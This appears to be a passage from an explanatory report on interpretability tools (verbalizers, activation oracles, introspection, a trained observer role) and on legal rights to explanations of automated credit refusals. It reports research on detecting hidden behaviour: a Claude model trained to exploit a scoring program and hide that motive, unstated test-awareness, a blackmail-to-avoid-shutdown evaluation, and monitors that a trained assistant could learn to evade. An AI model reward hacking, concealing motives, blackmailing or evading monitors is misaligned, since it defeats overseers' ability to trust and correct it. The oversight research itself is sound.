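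At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they show Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and ask it to guess which features a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the guesses. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

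The second stage trains the verbalizer without guesses, using reinforcement learning to make it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small rebuilding error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild vectors from whatever the verbalizer currently writes. A penalty stops the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The finished autoencoders had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

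The target must be a language model because the copies have to write and read sentences, which rules out the bank's loan network. Each description is also local, covering only one layer at one token of one text.

### Why accurate rebuilding does not make the text true

The formula does not measure whether the descriptions are true. Suppose the target processes only texts about loans and texts about football. The verbalizer could write "a recipe for soup" for every vector from a loan text and "a storm at sea" for every vector from a football text. The reconstructor would learn this code and could tell the two kinds of vector apart perfectly, although both descriptions are false. A network that selects words before it answers can develop a code in the same way.

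Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. Rebuilding from the altered descriptions was only slightly worse, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning and not in odd patterns of wording. But the test can't detect a code made of false statements, because statements like those about the soup and the storm would keep their meaning in French.

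A post on the Alignment Forum, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, shows that such an autoencoder is possible. The researchers trained two on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used ordinary guesses from Claude as the warm start for the first, and statements they had asked Claude to make false for the second. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but 99.3% of the second one's claims did not fit the text the target had processed. Even in the first, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

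Part of the reason may be that descriptions tend to end by quoting the token at which the vector was recorded, and Claude usually quoted it correctly even when it was supposed to write falsehoods. An autoencoder whose warm start used only these final paragraphs reached 0.67. The rest of a description may therefore help little in rebuilding the vector, so the verbalizer could make up that text with little effect on the result.

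The experiment used an old, small model and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were right, as were 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the small autoencoder, even though nearly all of the small autoencoder's claims were wrong.

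Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that false claims are common and did not become rarer with training. One description of a short poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the poem. They advise users to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these were more often true.

Anyone can check the verbalizer's claims about the text by reading it, but there is no such check for a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of claim have similar error rates. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from the vector that the target model never inferred.

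### Checking the descriptions by other means

The researchers therefore tested several descriptions with independent methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned "rabbit", the word that later ended the rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two rebuilt vectors, and added it to the target's own vector at that token:

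h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets how strong the change is. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat".

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference at a single token. This made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did. The result is good evidence that the description captured something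 the model was using, though the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Other descriptions led to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with a prompt translated into English and an answer still in the original language.

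In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced its features, as others at Anthropic had done for 36 + 59, and the trace supported this.

An auditor can also sometimes combine many local descriptions into a global finding. Anthropic reused the version of Claude that it had trained to exploit quirks in a scoring program and to hide this motive, and had an automated auditor try to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the descriptions but not the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other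 interpretation tools.

#### Signs that the model recognised a test

Developers test whether a model behaves safely by putting it in invented situations. If the model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they may also suspect it without writing it down.

To look for unwritten suspicions of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the verbalizer describe the vectors at 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a sign of such suspicion in any of the 50 descriptions. This happened for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems often used to measure ability. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important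 files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned a suspicion. It was below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice to sample 50 tokens per response. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware by accident. The method can also miss real suspicions. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method found fewer suspicions than Claude had openly written, because most of the sampled tokens came from other parts of a long response. The researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

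Comparisons support the method. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, the rate rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to resemble real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations in that experiment, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

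The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each vector, so using it to describe every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Activation oracles

A verbalizer writes whatever helps rebuild the vector, which may not be what the engineer wants to know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains models, called activation oracles, to answer specific questions about activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Like a verbalizer, an oracle starts from the same model as its target.

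Training an oracle takes about a million examples with known answers. Some questions concern instructions that the target received, some ask for a yes or no about the text it was processing, and others ask for the words just before or after the recorded activations. The engineer's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the software adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder, after adjusting its length:

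h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then h has length 5 and v has direction (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Only the direction of v affects the result, so the oracle can accept vectors of any size.

In the hardest test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle had to guess a secret word. Other researchers had trained 20 models, each with a different word, to give hints about the word without ever writing it. The word wasn't in the prompt either, so an oracle could get it only from the activations. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretation tool. When a model was following secret instructions in an encoded form, the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Methods that only prompt the target did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

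An oracle gives an answer without showing the steps that led to it. The question can also suggest the answer. If an engineer asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may answer yes because that sounds likely, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift the scores by about 10%. One of these oracles gave a made-up story about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks.

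#### How far to trust an answer

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles usually answer even when they have little information to base an answer on. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, looked for a confidence measure that would show which answers to trust. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples per method for each oracle.

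The obvious method is to ask the oracle how confident it is from 0 to 100. An auditor can also ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If 15 of the 20 answers are "blue", the confidence is 75%. An auditor who has a list of the 20 possible words can also have the oracle score each one and choose the word with the highest score.

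The table shows how often the oracles were right and how well each confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones. The separation score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Oracle for | Right in free text | Right with a list | Separation: stated number | Separation: 20 repeats | Separation: list |
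|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence score that the oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. For Gemma-2-9B, the score was 100 on essentially every sample, although only 21.7% of the answers were right. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

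The other methods show that the oracles do contain information about their own reliability. The oracles also contain more information about the secret word than they write. Most of their wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", and on those samples the list method found the right word in a third to a half of cases. The models that Cheah and colleagues trained likewise recognised influences that they left out of their explanations.

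An auditor looking for a hidden motive rarely has a list of 20 candidates. Without one, repeating the question is the safest choice, although it takes 20 answers instead of one.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Verbalizers and oracles usually start as copies of the target model. This is convenient, and it might also make them better, if a model can describe itself more accurately than another model can. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

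In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained different models to explain the same target model. In one task, the explainer had to describe the inputs that activate a given feature inside the target. In another, it had to predict how the target's answer would change if researchers replaced some of its activations, for example by taking activations from when it processes "Rome is the capital of" and inserting them when it processes "Paris is the capital of". In the third, it had to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer. The researchers obtained the correct answers by using existing interpretation tools and rerunning the target.

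Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 for describing Llama's. When Qwen3-8B was the target, it predicted the effect of replaced activations exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama. On the hint task, Qwen3-8B was right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% and 8.9% on these two tasks, so it needed training to use any advantage it had in explaining itself.

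#### The reply from a shared representation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that the copy's advantage comes from how the models are built. Each model encodes information in its own way, so a copy of the target already uses the target's encoding, while a different model first has to learn to translate it. On this view, the copy's better score is not evidence of introspection.

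Li and colleagues' results fit this reply well. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the target, described the target's features as well as the target did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6 at describing whole activation vectors, compared with the target's 49.7. Its score rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a component to translate between the two encodings. Li and colleagues also suggest that a model makes a good explainer when its activations are similar to the target's.

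The reply is less convincing for the hint task, where both explainers received ordinary text rather than a vector to translate. Qwen3-8B may have done better on this task by working out what it would answer with and without the hint. Singh and colleagues, discussing another study, accept this kind of self-simulation as privileged access but not as introspection, because the model only has to run its normal computation and read off the result.

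They require two things for introspection in the strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must have a representation of its own states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector gets too long. The rule could be very accurate, but it would monitor only the vector's length.

Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had added a concept to their activations. They repeated it on open-weight models and included a test in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected added concepts better than chance, but they also often reported an intervention when only the prompt had changed.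 The models still could not tell the two kinds of manipulation apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate option, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

Another experiment asked models to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the input words predicted these labels at least as well, so the models did not need access to their activations either. They conclude that these experiments have not shown introspection, not that models are incapable of it.

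An engineer who wants accurate descriptions of a model can save a lot of work by training a copy of that model to give them, and may not mind whether the descriptions come from introspection or from a shared encoding. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores for describing its own activations and features. With the same share of the data, Qwen3-8B reached only 24% to 66% of its final scores for describing Llama's activations and features, and its final scores were lower than Llama's.

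#### Conflicting results on behaviour

The evidence is mixed for models that predict their own behaviour rather than describe their activations. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had an advantage even for the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning before answering, so the advantage cannot come only from access to a private chain of thought.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour. A model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well as one trained on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a study in which models judged the setting that controls the randomness of output no better for themselves than for other models.

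### Training an observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds a new role, the observer, to the model itself, rather than using a copy that reads recorded activations. Chat models already distinguish the user's turns from the assistant's. The observer gets its own turns, in which it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The assistant never receives these answers as input.

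The first stage of training used two kinds of questions. Some asked what the assistant would do next, and the researchers took the correct answers from samples of its replies. For others, they instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, then hid the instruction and asked the observer about the assistant's behaviour. Further training rewarded the observer only for correctly predicting how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt, whereas the assistant's own training may favour pleasing answers.

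The researchers tested the observer on Qwen3.6-27B with cases outside its training, such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. It detected them with an average AUROC of 0.907. Training the assistant to be honest gave 0.864, having a more capable model read the conversation gave 0.828, an activation oracle gave 0.796, and asking the assistant gave 0.776. Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming or easier to read, since asking it directly then gave 0.892, up from 0.776.

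The researchers trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B to test whether the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But both scores are well below the 0.828 of an outside model without this training, so the training may have suited the two models badly, and this may explain part of the observer's lead over them. The study also covers only one assistant and only yes-or-no judgements, and the test of cheating had just 40 cases.

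The observer is closer to an explanation than a verbalizer or an oracle is, because it belongs to the same network as the assistant and learned its role in training. But it serves the people who oversee the model more than the people who use it. Its training also doesn't require it to describe the assistant's internal states, since the researchers check its answers only against visible behaviour. They ask, "Is this introspection or modeling?", and leave the question open. They also advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might then learn to behave in ways the observer can't detect.

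## A refused credit application: explanations for the person affected

Most people who read a model's activations work on models. An applicant refused credit can't record activations or send test inputs, and she may not even know which company's model scored her, so she depends on what the law requires that company to tell her. The leading European case on this began with a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

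### A contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a new or extended contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm. These facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which refers to the customer as CK.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The firm appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not let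 her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the firm had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing new in the meantime.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court now had to work out exactly what the firm owed her. It appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
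- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

CK had good reason to check it. The score Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this as a clear sign that the firm's information was false. It asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to. The Court of Justice interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the dispute.

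### What the company has to tell her

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. In that case, a scoring firm can't object that only the phone company made a decision.

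On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be short, accessible and in plain language. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how.

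The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations. "Meaningful" becomes "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and something closer to "important" in Spanish, and they decided that the information should be all of these. But they relied more on the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets a person contest a fully automated decision and give her own view, and she can hardly do either without knowing the reasons for the decision.

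The Court also held that a company can't comply by just handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complicated model doesn't excuse the company from explaining. A bank whose network has 12,100 weights would therefore fail to comply if it printed them all or said there were too many to explain. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

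Because of the words "actually applied", the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. If the real profiling differed from the equally weighted score that CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. CK has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list or give her a way to test the firm's explanation herself.

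#### Trade secrets

The ruling on trade secrets partly fills that gap. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this. So even if CK never sees the formula, a judge may see it and compare it with what the firm told CK.

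Companies can still refuse some requests. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a person's request for their own data may be abusive if its sole purpose is to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR. Someone who wants to know why a lender turned her down has a different purpose.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers the score alongside other evidence, the right may not apply, depending on how heavily the officer relies on the score. The EU's AI Act has a broader rule. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when an organisation bases that decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems.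 The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, except where the system only detects fraud. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR explanation does. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR, and Article 86 would matter more to an applicant whose loan officer made a real choice.

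It is unclear whether that applicant can use this right yet. The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they did not postpone Article 86, which therefore falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, and those start only on 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. An applicant could argue that the right already exists, but she can't count on winning before December 2027.

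Even then, the amended Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private bank that installs its network in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

BEUC worries instead that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It wants companies to explain their decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation. Above all, it wants the explanation to help people recognise a breach of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. That standard is demanding, because a letter about how to get accepted next time could be accurate and still give the applicant no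 hint of a breach.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American rules require less but are more specific. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses must disclose its principal reasons, though giving more than four is unlikely to help. Stating only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, according to the text of the regulation quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

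The lender must give the reasons it actually used. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if the car's age has no obvious connection to repaying a loan. If she passed an automated stage and a member of staff then rejected her, the reasons must come from the staff member's review. A lender that buys a credit score can't simply pass on the factors behind it, because they don't count as the lender's own reasons for refusing.

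But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short, and the commentary doesn't require it to tell her how much longer she would have needed to stay. An American notice can therefore be faithful without making clear what she should do.

The bureau had published extra guidance on refusals by complex algorithms, including CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), which described the notices as a way for people to improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistakes. The bureau withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular as withdrawn too. The bureau no longer wanted to issue guidance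 of this kind, but it did not dispute the content in its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Withdrawing the guidance did not change the regulation, and the commentary contains no exception for models that a lender finds hard to explain.

### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose a bank estimates the risk of default with a formula short enough to check by hand:

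risk = 0.20 + 0.05 × debt + 0.10 × late payments − 0.04 × monthly income

Debt and income are in thousands of euros, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.50. One applicant owes €6,300, has made one late payment and earns €2,500 a month. The table shows how her risk adds up, alongside two groups she could be compared with.

| | The applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those just accepted |
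|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | €6,300: 0.315 | €4,000: 0.200 | €7,000: 0.350 |
| Late payments | 1: 0.100 | 0.2: 0.020 | 0.2: 0.020 |
| Monthly income | €2,500: −0.100 | €2,500: −0.100 | €2,000: −0.080 |
| Constant | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Risk | 0.515 | 0.320 | 0.490 |

#### Feature weights

The bank could tell her how much each item counted, but the answer depends on whom she is compared with. Compared with the average applicant, her debt added 0.115 to her risk and her late payment added 0.08, so debt was the main problem. Compared with applicants who were narrowly accepted, her debt counted in her favour, and only the late payment counted against her.

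In the United States, the CFPB commentary allows a lender to choose its reasons using either comparison, or another method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore truthfully give the same applicant different reasons, with one listing debt first and the other naming only the late payment.

A list like this, written in plain words, would probably meet much of what the European ruling requires, since it shows which data the bank used and roughly how much each piece mattered. A page of decimals would face the same objection as the formula. If the bank used a neural network, it would have to estimate how much each piece of data mattered with a tool such as LIME or SHAP, and an unstable estimate is a poor description of the procedure "actually applied".

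#### A counterfactual

The bank could instead write, "With €300 less debt, we would have accepted you." At €6,000 of debt, her risk is exactly 0.50. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their method looks for an altered application x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the real application and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first part penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the application. The method raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It divides each change by how much that item typically varies between people, so that euros of debt can be compared with euros of income.

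Suppose debts typically differ from the middle value by €2,000 and monthly incomes by €500. Paying off €300 is then a change of 300/2,000 = 0.15. Earning €375 more a month would also bring her risk to 0.50, but that is a change of 375/500 = 0.75. The search therefore selects the €300 repayment.

A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the application to be approved. The bank can find one for any model by running the model on altered applications, and can confirm it with one more run. It is also the only one of the four answers that the Court suggested. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that feature attributions may not even show which way to change a feature.

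A single counterfactual may still be too little, because the ruling also requires that she understand which of her data the bank used. The choice of counterfactual matters too. The expert's list in CK's case included date of birth, address and sex. If a score depended on sex, "we would have accepted you if you were a man" would be very useful for a woman to know, but the company would have little reason to tell her.

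*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) raises further problems. A change in a number may not correspond to anything a person can do, and an action that changes one number may change others. If the applicant finds the €300 by missing another payment, her risk goes from 0.50 to 0.60. The bank may also replace its model before she applies again, so a letter could avoid misunderstanding by giving the date of the decision and making no promise about the next one.

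#### A general description

The bank could tell the applicant that it considers debt, late payments and income, and that debt and late payments make a refusal more likely. This describes how the bank treats all applicants, including those it accepts, so it doesn't tell her why it refused her.

The Court wants an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism, so a general description would probably fail on its own. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting was one such description, and the Austrian court had already found it inadequate in 2019. But a general description would supply the list of data that the counterfactual lacks, and the two would fit together in a short letter.

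#### A reason the model writes

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses the applicant and writes that she has not lived at her address for long enough. This explanation gives a reason that could justify the refusal. It may also be the real reason, but models often leave out or misdescribe what influenced their answers.

The bank could test the explanation by resubmitting the application with ten years at the same address. If the model then consistently accepts her, the bank has evidence for the reason and a counterfactual to put in the letter. If the model still refuses her, the address may have played some part, but the bank shouldn't present it as the reason without better evidence. Without such a test, a European court or an American regulator would have little reason to believe that the explanation describes the decision.

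### Who counts as a consumer

CK is one of several people who might need an explanation of her score. Staff who operate a scoring system need to know when a score is unreliable, for instance because a record is missing. The phone company decides whether to offer a contract, so it needs to know when to overrule the score. CK needs to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The court's expert, in effect an auditor, had to find out whether the firm's account was true.

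The same explanation rarely suits them all. Most customers would have had little use for the formula and the list of other scores, but an auditor needs them. The Court was therefore consistent in rejecting the formula as an explanation for CK while making sure that an authority or judge can obtain it when the company claims secrecy. A single counterfactual can help CK a great deal, but an auditor who wants to know whether the firm scores women and men differently would need to compare thousands of cases.

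Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Most of the explanation methods these organisations used helped machine learning engineers debug models, rather than helping people like CK who were affected by them. The interviews took place well before the Austrian ruling, so companies may have changed since. They suggest, though, that a company ordered to explain a refusal may start with tools it acquired for another purpose.

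### Do explanations help people decide?

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people automated decisions with different styles of explanation and asked how just the decisions seemed. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so the second result is closer to her situation. Asking whether a decision seems just is also a weak test of an explanation, because a bank could pass it with a soothing letter that hides an error.

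In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people do tasks with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is a serious problem for a loan officer, who is there to catch the cases where the score is wrong. Explanations can have the opposite effect when the fault is obvious, as in the husky experiment, where students lost trust in a bad classifier after seeing LIME's highlights.

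Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should begin with the decision an explanation is supposed to improve. They use statistical decision theory to work out how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation. If the ideal decision-maker would gain nothing, there is little point in testing the explanation on real people. If the possible gain is large but real people don't achieve it, the presentation may be at fault.

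We need to know what the applicant is deciding before we can judge how useful the bank's letter is. Suppose she has €300 and can either pay off some of her debt or spend it on something that won't affect her score. If she picks at random, she has a 50% chance of making the change that would get her accepted. The counterfactual, that she would have been accepted with €300 less debt, raises this to 100%, as long as the bank keeps its formula and nothing else about her changes. But it is almost no help in deciding whether to complain of sex discrimination, because €300 less debt could change the outcome just as easily whether or not the formula includes sex.

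## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The bank found the counterfactual in its letter, about €300 of debt, by rerunning altered applications through its model, so the explanation came from outside the model. But the letter went to a consumer, and under the working distinction consumers typically get explanations from the model itself. The table compares this case with the other methods, and its last column lists who mostly uses each one, as far as studies have recorded this.

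| Method | Source of the account | Learned? | Access needed | Works on | Covers | Meant for | Mostly used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Separate surrogate | Fitted afterwards to the model's outputs | Inputs and outputs | Any model | One prediction | Designers and consumers | Designers |
| t-SNE | Separate program | No | Activations | Any network | A whole dataset | Designers | Designers |
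| Attention weights | The model's own calculation | Yes, along with the task | Internal weights | Models with attention | One input | Designers and consumers | Researchers |
| Concept bottleneck | A step that the answer depends on | Yes, usually from labelled concepts | Control of training | Models with this design | One decision, plus the last step for all | Experts who use the output | Researchers |
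| Self-explanation | The model's own text | Yes, largely from human writing | A chat window | Language models | One answer | Whoever asked | Users and researchers |
| Verbalizer or oracle | A trained copy of the model | Yes, in separate training | Activations and a copy | Language models | A few activations | Researchers | Researchers |
| Counterfactual letter | A search outside the model | No | Inputs and outputs | Any model | One decision | The person refused | Little evidence |

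t-SNE is an outside tool, yet nobody can map a network without its activations. A self-explanation comes from the model itself, yet a customer can get one through a chat window. Whether a tool runs outside the model therefore doesn't settle how much access its user needs.

The entries under "Learned?" are also less clear-cut than the working distinction suggests. LIME's surrogate is fitted to data, so in a loose sense LIME learns its explanation too, but it learns from another model's outputs after that model's training has ended. A verbalizer learns in much the same way from activations.

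### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

"Model-agnostic" can describe a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, or one that works across different model designs. Zhong uses both senses in the same paper, calling GFGE model-agnostic because it suits linear models, trees and neural networks, and calling an explainer model-agnostic if it can work from input-output queries.

A tool can be called model-agnostic because it never looks inside the model or because it works on models of any design. The two senses usually coincide, since a tool that never looks inside a model can't depend on its design. But t-SNE is model-agnostic only in the second sense, because it needs the network's activations.

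Self-explanations are model-agnostic in one sense but not the other. Like LIME, they require access only to a model's inputs and outputs, so a customer can ask any chat model for one, whatever its internal design. But the model also has to produce words, which LIME doesn't require, so the method fails on most models.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes two tools for people such as refused borrowers, which differ in the same respect. Quantitative Input Influence measures how much each variable, or combination of variables, contributed to a refusal, and its developers intend it for a wide range of classifiers. David Barbella and co-workers built their tool for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends on a few nearby training examples, called support vectors. The tool finds the support vectors nearest to an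 applicant, which indicate how close she came to getting the loan. It would not work on the bank's network, which has no support vectors.

### From single decisions to the whole model

Most of these methods cover one decision or one input, but an engineer or auditor wants to know about thousands. The usual remedy is to combine explanations of single cases. SP-LIME picks a few representative ones, and the auditor of the quirk-exploiting Claude combined many verbalizer descriptions. Zhong also mentions methods that aggregate attributions or counterfactuals over a whole dataset.

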